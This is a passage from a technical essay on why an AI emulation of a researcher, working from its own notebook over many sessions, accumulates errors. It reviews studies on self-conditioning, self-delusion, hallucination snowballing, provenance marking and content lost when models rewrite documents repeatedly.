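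Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts human text, correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error per token on human text, but only at 0.40 with the error accumulated on generated text. An emulation could therefore do very well on a laboratory's test of predicting the original researcher's unpublished papers and still do badly when working from its own notebook.

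### The argument that long outputs must fail

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the pessimistic case on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model generates text piece by piece, each depending on the ones before.) If each step is right with probability p, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent accuracy, a 200-step run has a 13 per cent chance of containing no mistakes.

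*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) identifies two assumptions behind this formula. Every step has the same accuracy, independent of the other steps, and the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. The paper also shows that, under the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step makes a much longer task feasible. A model with accuracy p per step can complete ln s / ln p steps with probability s. For an even chance of success, this is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent.

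If mistakes make later mistakes more likely, the steps are not independent. This makes LeCun's conclusion no worse, because he counts a run as failed at its first error, and nothing that happens afterwards can lower pⁿ. The dependence matters only if a run can survive an error, because it then affects how many more errors follow and how hard it is to recover.

A researcher can recover from errors. In the earlier illustration, a 20 per cent chance of return per session cut the expected number of off-course sessions from 114 to 9. It is less clear whether language models can correct themselves without outside help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, cites a finding that when a model relies only on its own judgement to correct itself, its reasoning does not reliably improve and can get worse. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but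 deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at reaching. If that is right, the problem could grow as models improve. LeCun's second assumption is clearly false where a proof assistant rejects a lemma or a program crashes, but it may be nearly true where nothing ever contradicts a bad definition.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task so easy that any failure would come from its length. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running sum and wrote only the new sum. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

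All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost without error when doing only one of these. They mainly had difficulty keeping track of a sum while doing both.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever sum it had written before, so one wrong sum did not automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

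Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

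The exception was the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't have this effect, although it is hard to construct a fair history of flawed reasoning for such a test.

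Two other remedies partly helped. When Sinha and colleagues told the models to recheck the previous sum at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but rechecking used up their room for text sooner, and they then did worse. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. A sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns, helped the one model they report results for, and a shorter window helped more.

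Keeping a running sum is very different from doing research. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published records of failed runs by AI agents, and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in 20 per cent of the failures on questions for a general assistant, 33 per cent on online shopping and 48 per cent on household tasks in a text simulation. They made these judgements by hand, and an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, whatever its history contains.

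### Errors carried forward and errors newly made

Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) separated several things that a running sum mixes together. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, kept a ledger for 400 steps. For each record, it had to add two numbers, copy a code, recognise any code it had seen before, and write a counter that went up by one each time. Its own answers stayed in its history.

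The counter was correct in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. Serval then changed one counter value in the history, at about step 100, to ten above the correct value. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false value and never corrected it. Under the scoring used by Sinha and colleagues, the model made no further mistakes, because 112 correctly follows 111 even if the true count is 102.

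A notebook can go wrong in both ways. The emulation's false claim in session 9, that its probe works on models of any size, is like the altered counter. The emulation may reason correctly from that claim in sixty later sessions and still reach false conclusions. Self-conditioning would instead cause more new mistakes, perhaps in experiments unrelated to the probe. Correcting the session 9 entry would remove the source of the first problem, but it would hardly affect the second if the notebook had many other errors.

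Serval found that irrelevant text can also cause errors, even when it contains nothing false. Putting a block of unrelated prose before every record made the counter fail in all 20 runs, but had little or no effect on addition and copying. Even without the block, the model became less reliable at recognising old codes over time, and the error rate rose from about 0.2 per cent per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1 per cent afterwards. In many of the late errors, the model claimed to have seen a code that was new. An emulation with the same weakness might drop a promising idea because it wrongly believed it had already tried it. These results come from one small model on one artificial task.

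The separation of length from past mistakes holds up more widely. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, built tasks in mathematics, logic, code and translation where every piece of a long answer has exactly one correct value. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and also deliberately altered parts of the answers. Wrong earlier pieces and length each made later pieces worse, but the harm from length was bounded. The overall correctness of the earlier text mattered more than whether the nearest pieces were correct.

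### Whether thinking would protect a research loop

Sinha and colleagues read the thinking models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The models didn't need those answers in that task, because they could still see every word and the whole dictionary and could recompute the sum from scratch. But an emulation in session 70 cannot redo 69 sessions of experiments and proofs before it starts work, which is why the laboratory keeps a notebook.

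In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models in a situation closer to this one. They gave each model a problem with one or two wrong solutions, mostly written by other models, and told it to check each solution before producing a new answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
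|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 82 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67 | 55 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52 | 19 | 21 |

Qwen3 belongs to the family that completely ignored wrong answers in the running sum. But on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 78 per cent to 43 with one wrong draft and to 25 with two. The protection therefore seems to depend as much on the task as on the model, and in particular on whether the model can disregard its history or has to engage with it.

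Most scores fell even when models were told the draft was wrong. In the Game of 24, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were. Some models recovered when they had correctly rejected the draft themselves, but even then GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy.

One of these experiments closely resembles the research loop. GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, read its own solution, wrote another, and repeated this with its weights unchanged. Its accuracy gradually declined. When the same model instead wrote many independent solutions and took a majority vote, accuracy rose. Cheng and colleagues chose this model because wrong drafts affected it severely, so its decline shows that such a loop can deteriorate, but not how often this happens.

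The strongest models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did much better. They lost nothing on some sets of contest problems and at most about six percentage points on others, and with so few problems, part of that loss could be chance. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports less reassuring results. It placed mistakes in the earlier turns of a conversation and tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on spatial reasoning. How well Claude did on a problem without such mistakes only moderately predicted how well it did after two of them (a rank correlation of 0.52). *Pigeonholing* interprets this as evidence that even an initially confident model can be led astray, but the correlation does not measure how far accuracy fell. None of these experiments includes a flagship model from the second half of 2026, and the newest models may well be more resistant.

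Contest problems also make it easy to resist a draft's mistakes, because a strong model can solve the problem itself and see that its answer differs from the draft's. The emulation can check a lemma the same way. But if session 12 misreports an experiment that took a week of computing, session 13 can't discover the error by reasoning alone.

Training an emulation to be less easily misled by its earlier mistakes may also make it resemble the original researcher less. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning protects thinking models partly by weakening their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. That tendency is also what makes the emulation write like the original.

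An emulation can be misled by its notes and still be faithful. People anchor on information too, and Cheng and colleagues point out that it can keep influencing them after they learn it is false. A faithful emulation should share this bias with the original researcher, like any other. Exposure bias makes the emulation unfaithful only to the extent that bad entries affect it more than they would affect the original, or differently. Nobody seems to have measured this, since all the experiments above score models against correct answers or reference texts, and none gives the same flawed history to a person.

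### An illustration of feedback

A small calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the effect. The numbers are invented. Suppose that each entry in the notebook is wrong with probability 1 per cent plus k times the share of earlier entries that are wrong. If this share settles at some value x, then

x = 0.01 + kx, so x = 0.01 / (1 − k)

The share tends to 2 per cent for k = 0.5 and to 10 per cent for k = 0.9. Once k reaches 1, no value below 100 per cent satisfies the equation, and the share keeps rising. (The probability itself stops at 100 per cent.)

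| k | Share wrong in the long run | Average share after 200 sessions | The same, if the first entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.9% | 9.8% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 4.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |

The average share can take a very long time to approach its long-run value. With k = 0.9, it would take billions of sessions to reach 9 per cent, and after 200 sessions it is hard to tell k = 0.9 from k = 1. Runs also vary widely around the average, with most having few errors and a few having very many. A wrong first entry is so harmful because it is the only entry session 2 reads. The model exaggerates this effect, since a real emulation would not lose all its competence after one mistake, but an early error does have more sessions in which to cause others.

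We can roughly estimate k as the increase in a model's error rate when everything it reads is wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' results, this increase is below 0.07 for GPT-5 on every set of contest problems. About the largest increase they report is 0.53, for Qwen3-32B on the Game of 24 with two wrong drafts. If errors spread only this way, the error rate in a strong model's notebook would stay close to the model's basic rate of 1 per cent.

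But entries in a notebook also serve as premises. Suppose each session relies on three randomly chosen earlier entries, and its own entry is wrong if any of them is. While errors are rare, a share x of wrong entries adds about 3x to the chance that the next entry is wrong, so k is about 3 and the share climbs toward 100 per cent. Even if each session relies on just one unchecked entry, k is almost 1. If the emulation checks its premises and catches 80 per cent of the false ones, k falls from 3 to 0.6, and the share levels off at 2.5 per cent. Resistance to bad drafts doesn't help, because a session that reasons perfectly from a false premise still adds a false conclusion. The share of wrong entries depends on how many earlier results each session uses and how many of their errors it can catch.

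### Showing the emulation less of its notebook

Limiting what each session reads is the obvious remedy, but it suits research less well than it suited the running sum. The sliding window worked there because, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the next sum depends only on the previous sum and the new word. Few steps in research depend on so little. If the emulation saw only its last twenty entries, it would lose the reasons for decisions it made in the first month, and might repeat experiments that had already failed.

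A window also does little against errors that later entries repeat. In Serval's ledger, the false counter could have survived even if only the last line had been visible. If the emulation adopts a bad definition in session 5 and uses it in every later entry, the definition will still be in view in session 150, but the argument for it will no longer be in the window.

*LEAD* (2026) found that, on long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, giving the model each step in isolation improved reliability more than truncating the context did. Its proposed method keeps some neighbouring steps in view so that the model can still correct errors. In the research loop, a session might receive one question and only the entries relevant to it. If the emulation selects those entries, its mistaken beliefs will influence the selection.

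Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce that influence by having the model write a general strategy before seeing any draft, then use the strategy to decide which parts of the draft to keep. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47 per cent with no draft, 17 per cent with a wrong one and 44 per cent with a filtered one. Gains were smaller for other models and tasks, and the procedure at least doubles the compute needed. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it found an error in a draft. This made wrong drafts less harmful, but the model made worse use of correct ones. That is a serious drawback for a research loop, because most of a good notebook is correct.

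Adding text can work better than removing it, provided the added text is correct. In Serval's experiment, a short, exact statement of the true count before every message corrected all 20 altered runs within two steps. When the irrelevant prose was also present, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without this reminder and in none with it. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Only 4 of the 15 runs that received one finished without another counter error.

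A laboratory could copy this by putting a list of verified results at the top of the notebook in every session. Serval had the true count and could supply it at every step, but nobody has a complete list of correct results for an open research problem. A proof assistant can contribute the lemmas it has checked, and a technician can rerun the cheaper experiments, but neither can verify that the definition adopted in session 5 was the right one.

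## Self-delusion: when the emulation takes its own guesses for evidence

An entry can mislead later sessions without containing a mistake. Suppose the emulation has no evidence on some question and writes down a sensible guess in the words the original researcher uses for things she knows. A later session that reads the guess as her report will be too sure of it, even if the guess is right. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term self-delusion for a model treating statements or actions it generated as evidence about facts it never observed. Self-conditioning is a different problem because it requires a history that contains errors.

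### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the mechanism with two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of many such games. The records show which box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew beforehand.

The model predicts these games as well as anyone could without her knowledge. Before she moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once she has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

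P(prize in 1 | she opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Here 1 is the probability that she opens box 1 when the prize is in it, and 0 is the probability that she opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right.

Now the model plays in her place. It samples its move from its own prediction, so it is equally likely to open either box. If it opens box 1, the record so far looks exactly like one of hers, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is ½. It would be just as certain after opening box 2.

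This calculation conditions on the move, which means that it uses the move as evidence, like any other observed fact. The correct calculation treats the move as an intervention, something that the hidden fact had no influence on. The usual notation for this is do(open 1). The model opens box 1 with the same probability q wherever the prize is, so

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

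The expert's choice of box was evidence because she knew where the prize was. The model chooses without that knowledge, so it can learn only from what it finds inside the box. If the model had the prize's location beforehand, the two calculations would agree, since there would be nothing left to infer. The correction also depends on knowing what causes what, because if opening a box put the prize inside, the model's certainty would be justified.

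### The same guess in a notebook

Suppose the original researcher's private notes contain many short verdicts on possible approaches, such as "contrast pairs fail here". She writes each one after an hour of work that leaves no record, perhaps some algebra on a whiteboard or a quick test that she deletes. Suppose also that 60 per cent of these approaches fail. She writes off 90 per cent of those that fail and 5 per cent of those that would have worked, which comes to 56 per cent of all the approaches (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05).

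An emulation trained on enough of these notes can learn to write off exactly 56 per cent too, but it can't learn which ones, because the notes leave out the work behind each decision.

| | If the approach fails | If the approach works | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original writes it off | 90% | 5% | 56% |
| Emulation writes it off | 56% | 56% | 56% |

In session 14 the emulation writes that contrast pairs fail, without having tried them. In the records, 96 per cent of such verdicts were right (0.54/0.56), so when the emulation reads its note in session 15, it gives the approach a 96 per cent chance of failing. The correct figure is still 60 per cent, because the note adds no evidence. Over many approaches, the original rejects one that would have worked 2 per cent of the time, and the emulation does so 22 per cent of the time.

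The overconfidence can also grow. If a later session takes up contrast pairs again, it now has an 87 per cent chance of writing another such verdict, up from 56 per cent. A reader who mistook the two entries for separate attempts would put the odds of failure at 486 to 1, although the evidence supports odds of 3 to 2.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then has to continue a text that names Maxwell as the author, and people who name an author usually know who it is. So the model goes on as if Maxwell had written the paper.

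### Why more records do not help

In covariate shift, a run reaches notebooks unlike any in the records, so the emulation predicts the original researcher's entries badly. But in session 14 the emulation predicts her entries as well as the notes allow, and the notebook in session 15 looks like dozens of her own. A laboratory that tested the emulation on her unpublished notes would find nothing wrong.

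The bounds on behaviour cloning don't apply here, because they assume that the original researcher chose each entry from the notebook alone, but her real entries also drew on her memory. If she had read the session 14 notebook with no memory of the project, she would have tried contrast pairs or written that nobody had. Session 14 is therefore unfaithful, even though it matches her records. Session 15 may well be faithful, because the original would also believe the verdict if she woke to that notebook and took it for her own.

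More notes of the same kind would only make the estimates of 56 and 96 per cent more precise. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has. They also explain why a laboratory can't easily remove it by training on records alone. Suppose a record shows the original researcher dropping an approach, but the model, practising on that record, keeps it. The record doesn't show what would have happened if she had kept it. A record of her keeping a similar approach can't fill the gap, because she probably kept that one for a reason the record omits. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021.

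### When results compete with earlier guesses

A research loop also receives real results, which should correct a bad guess. Ortega and colleagues tested this with a simulated five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. They had a program that didn't know the best arm imitate this expert for 20 rounds. Sometimes the program conditioned on its earlier pulls, and sometimes it treated them as interventions.

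In one run with conditioning, the program pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it got a reward only five times. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1), so conditioning on each pull multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 6. The lack of a reward divides those odds by only 3, so even an unrewarded pull doubles them. Of the three runs with conditioning that Ortega and colleagues print, one settled on the best arm and two mostly pulled a wrong one. In the three runs with interventions, the program tried more arms early on and ended by pulling mostly the best one. Six runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how often it does harm.

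This gets worse the better the original's judgement is, because her statements then outweigh more results. In the notebook example, a verdict multiplies the odds of failure by 18 (0.9/0.05). Suppose an experiment goes well 80 per cent of the time if the approach works and 20 per cent if it doesn't. One good result should lower the chance that contrast pairs fail from 60 per cent to 27. For an emulation that trusts its own verdict, the same result lowers it from 96 per cent to 87, and it takes three good results to bring it below half. A session that starts 96 per cent sure of failure is unlikely to run even the first experiment.

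### A padlock with a partly random code

Douglas and colleagues measured self-delusion in a small trained model. In their game, a padlock with 15 switches opened when the switches matched a secret code. Ten bits of the code were the same in every game and five were random. The players in the training data always knew the whole code, so they never needed a second try. The model saw their moves but not the code.

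A model trained this way can learn the ten fixed bits, but it has to guess the other five. After guessing, it assigned far too high a probability to the padlock opening, because the padlock had always opened for the expert players. Douglas and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 1.3863 between the model's predictions and the true chances, the same as for assigning certainty to an event with a one in four chance.

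They then let the model play, labelled each game a failure if the padlock stayed shut, and trained the model further on these games. The gap fell to 0.1773. The model's rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, while a model trained only on random moves had a rate of 0.05 per cent. The extra training made the model much less overconfident without making it much better at the game.

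Retraining needs these labels to correct the delusion. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining removes it if the hidden fact varies independently of the model's action and somebody observes what follows. Retraining without such feedback strengthens the delusion. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own text will only confirm its biases. A laboratory could let the emulation practise on short problems with checkable outcomes, but a research direction may take months to produce a label.

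### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden fact is who is acting. The model chooses its present action as if someone less able will choose the later ones. In their example game, the player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. An opening heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

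The training data come from players who choose at random. These players win a quarter of the time after opening with a diamond and half the time after opening with a heart, so two thirds of the winning games open with a heart. A model asked to continue a winning game will also open with a heart two thirds of the time, and it wins only half of those games. When it opens with a diamond, it always wins, because it picks the other two diamonds as every winner who opened that way did. Overall it wins two thirds of its games, but it would win all of them if it always opened with a diamond.

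Training the model on its own winning games corrects this, because it then always wins after a diamond. The share of games that open with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions such retraining leads to the best policy in the limit. They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked it to win against a random opponent. When the model moved first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. Their measure of incoherence fell after the first round but rose again after the second, which the theorem allows.

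Something similar could happen if a laboratory prompts the emulation for the notes of a project that succeeded. Most people who open with an ambitious conjecture fail, so safer openings are more common in successful projects. If the model assigns some probability to the writer being a weaker researcher than the original, it will favour a safe opening, even when it could have succeeded with the ambitious one. This is an inference from the work of Douglas and colleagues, who used only small models and simple games and name full-scale language models as the next step.

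### How language models treat their own statements

Leo Gao's post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, which treats GPT-3 as current, applied the same reasoning to language models. When a model imitates someone who knows more than it does, this is mathematically the same as guessing the missing facts and then acting as confidently as if it had observed them. Gao stressed that this fails silently. If the original researcher rarely reruns a baseline because she remembers the last result, the emulation will rerun it just as rarely, and the notebook won't show that anything is missing. Conversely, a model that knows more than the person can collect information it doesn't need. Gao saw the false statements of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence of the problem, though such statements can have other causes.

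A model can defend an answer with false claims that it would otherwise reject. Zhang, Press and colleagues showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always answered before explaining. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime, then claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues put such false claims to the models again in a fresh conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own as false and GPT-4 87 per cent. They call the pattern hallucination snowballing. Asking the models to reason step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but most of those that remained still involved snowballing.

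Self-delusion would explain this well. People who write that a number is not prime have usually found a factor, so the most likely continuation is a factorisation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, in which repeated or false text strengthens learned associations between words without any inference about a hidden fact. The results with prime numbers fit both explanations. The more useful finding for a research loop is that a model can often reject a claim when given it alone, though this only helps with claims like a factorisation and doesn't help with a report of an experiment.

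Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, which of two numbers was the latitude of a city. They then asked again, either showing or hiding its first answer. Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new information, because the model had produced it from the same knowledge. With no outside advice, the model never changed an answer that it could see. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

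Plain copying doesn't explain this. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model a wrong "first answer" to questions so easy that it always knew the right one, and it changed the wrong answer in about three quarters of cases. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see. All these models are now old. Gemma also gave opposing advice about two and a half times the weight it deserved, so a comment from outside may move an emulation away from a guess, though perhaps too far.

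Newer work suggests that the problem continues in larger models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much more often open models made a false claim after another false claim than after a supported one. The ratio was 1.08 in the smallest model and rose with size to 1.71. The larger models still did better overall. As size increased, the rate of false claims fell from 74 to 29 per cent after a supported claim, and from about 80 to about 50 per cent after a false one. False claims may also cluster partly because some parts of a topic are obscure. A standard measure of the model's uncertainty was about 30 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another than for the first one. This is the more troubling result for an emulation that works from its notes, because its confidence would then be a poor guide to which entries rest on a guess.

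A single false sentence in a model's reasoning can change its decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed another move to be correct, though no second look had taken place. The model always switched to the suggested move when it had given its own choice a probability below 70 per cent, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 95 per cent.

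### Marking where an entry came from

The obvious remedy is to mark each entry as observed, derived or guessed. If the emulation reads "contrast pairs fail here (guess, nobody has tested this)" in session 15, it can leave its estimate of the chance of failure at 60 per cent. In effect, the mark lets it treat the entry as an intervention, something it wrote itself, rather than as evidence that contrast pairs fail.

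If the emulation marks its own entries, the marks may be unreliable, because it generates them by imitation too. The original would have called her verdict "tested" because she had tested it, so a good imitation will also write "tested", even if it has tested nothing. The software that runs the experiments should therefore assign the mark "observed", and only to output that it has recorded itself. It should do so immediately, because a later check may not be able to recover the origin. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, points out that if a memory has no record of its origin, a later check can inspect only its wording. Even correct marks may still be lost. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists existing memory systems that lose an entry's origin when they update or condense it.

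He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, turn this into strict rules for what an agent may claim about its own history, such as having run a test. Nothing that depends on a guess can become an observation, however often the agent repeats it. Two entries support each other only if they go back to separate, accepted sources. Under these rules, the two verdicts on contrast pairs would not count as evidence, instead of giving odds of 486 to 1. He and Yu wrote 24 test cases, and in 19 of them an agent was about to assert something without support. Their rules blocked all 19, while a simple source label let 18 through. No language model took part, so the test checks only that the program follows its rules.

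There is some evidence that such a separation helps real models. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory in which every stored claim must point to the exact passage that supports it. On 400 questions about long conversations, it scored 48 out of 100, against 41 for the best of five other systems. The memory also searches differently, so the separation may not account for the whole gain. The questions concerned other people's statements rather than the model's own guesses.

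A model must also have learned how to use a mark. Ortega and colleagues advise treating a symbol and its intervened version as different symbols, which the model has to learn separately. Few human texts contain a mark for "generated by an imitation of the author", but many contain sentences like "I haven't tested this", so ordinary words may work better than a special code. They may still not be enough, because wrong drafts lowered most models' scores even when the models knew the drafts were wrong.

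### Outside results and people who know the hidden facts

Ortega and colleagues concede that self-delusion may hardly matter in many domains. If observations reveal enough about the hidden fact, the model's own statements add little. Suppose the notebook contains the full log of a test whose result is 100 times as likely if contrast pairs fail. Based on the log alone, the chance of failure is 99.3 per cent. Wrongly counting the verdict as evidence too raises it to 99.96 per cent, which would change no decision. Sessions full of code and measurements are therefore fairly safe, and conceptual work is again the most exposed.

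Ortega and colleagues propose training the model on answers from an expert who knows the hidden facts and says, after each of the model's moves, what he would have done. DAgger uses a similar method to reduce errors in unfamiliar situations, and it becomes less useful as the model's predictions improve. But when the expert knows facts that the model doesn't, even a model that predicts the expert perfectly needs his answers.

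The original can provide them for her old projects, as far as she remembers what she knew at the time. On the new problem, she doesn't know whether contrast pairs fail either. At session 14, her honest answer would often be that somebody has to run the test. Training on that answer would make the emulation less likely to write a verdict before running a test, though it would not settle whether contrast pairs fail.

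## Loss and distortion when notes are rewritten, summarised and reused

So far the emulation has only added entries to its notebook, and each session has read all of them. This becomes impractical over a long run. If each session adds a 1,000-token entry, 200 sessions produce 200,000 tokens, not counting code and experiment logs. Real systems therefore shorten their notes or show each session only some of them.

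Appending to a notebook leaves the old text alone, so it can lose only what a session learned and did not write down. Each rewrite, such as a tidier draft or a summary, can delete or alter anything in the notebook. Retrieval leaves the file intact but determines which entries a session sees, so a session may rely on an outdated entry and never see the later one that corrected it.

Frequent rewriting does harm even when each rewrite is good. Suppose the emulation rewrites the whole notebook after every session, and each rewrite keeps a given fact intact with probability 0.99. By session 200, a fact from session 1 has gone through 199 rewrites and has a 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 14 per cent, chance of being intact. If every session contributes equally many facts, about 43 per cent of them are intact at the end. With a rewrite only every twentieth session, the fact from session 1 would go through about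 ten rewrites and have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving. These figures assume that facts disappear independently and at a steady rate, but experiments suggest that much of the loss happens many facts at a time.

### Twenty edits to one document

Microsoft researchers measured this kind of loss in April 2026 with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 professional domains, including coding, crystallography and music notation. Scoring a long series of edits is hard because someone would have to write the correct final document first. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse, such as splitting a document into several files and then merging them, so a perfect editor would end up with the original document. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. A program written for each domain extracted the content and compared it with the original, ignoring formatting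 changes.

The researchers tested 19 models. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, damaged about 25 per cent of the content on average by the end. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives a range of 19 to 34 per cent for strong models. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 preserved 73 per cent after 20 interactions and 59 per cent after 100, so the damage continued at a slower rate.

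Longer documents suffered more, and the difference grew with the number of edits. The table gives the percentage of content that GPT-5.4 preserved.

| Length of document | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97 | 96 | 91 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94 | 83 | 79 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90 | 72 | 60 |

A notebook would pass 10,000 tokens in its tenth session. Adding irrelevant files to the model's working folder did more harm as the run went on. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 had preserved 72 per cent of the content with these files present and 78 per cent without them. All four models tested with tools to run code and edit files did slightly worse than they did without the tools.

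Although average scores declined smoothly, in a single run a model typically got through several round trips with almost no damage, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80 per cent of the damage. By the twentieth interaction, at least one such drop had occurred in 38 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 96 per cent with the much older GPT-4o. Stronger models made about as many small errors as weaker ones, but their large failures came later and less often.

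Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. The second pattern is more worrying for a laboratory that lets its emulation rewrite the notebook, because a program can detect forty missing entries more easily than a change from "fails on small models" to "fails on all models".

The laboratory can at least check preservation without the original researcher, because it has the notebook from before the rewrite and another model or a technician can compare the two versions. Microsoft makes a similar point in response to the attention the study received, saying that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, while the study used only a simple set-up with little checking between steps. The researchers intended the benchmark as a stress test, and it does not measure whether the models completed useful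 work.

Models also preserved Python code better than ordinary prose such as recipes and fiction, losing less than 1 per cent of the code on average. An emulation's analysis scripts may therefore stay intact through many revisions while the paragraphs that interpret the results get worse. Models are improving quickly at this task. GPT-4o preserved only 15 per cent of the content after 20 interactions, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72 per cent. Flagship models released since then may do considerably better.

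### The telephone game

Other experiments pass a text through a long chain of rewrites. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts along such chains. Biases too small to matter in a single output can add up over a chain. In the study, these properties tended to move towards particular values, called attractors, which depended on the model, the instructions and the initial text.

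Notes have to preserve facts as well as tone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short documents into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined for dropping a large rock. After 100, a small car was receiving compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost factual accuracy about a quarter as fast through French as through Thai.

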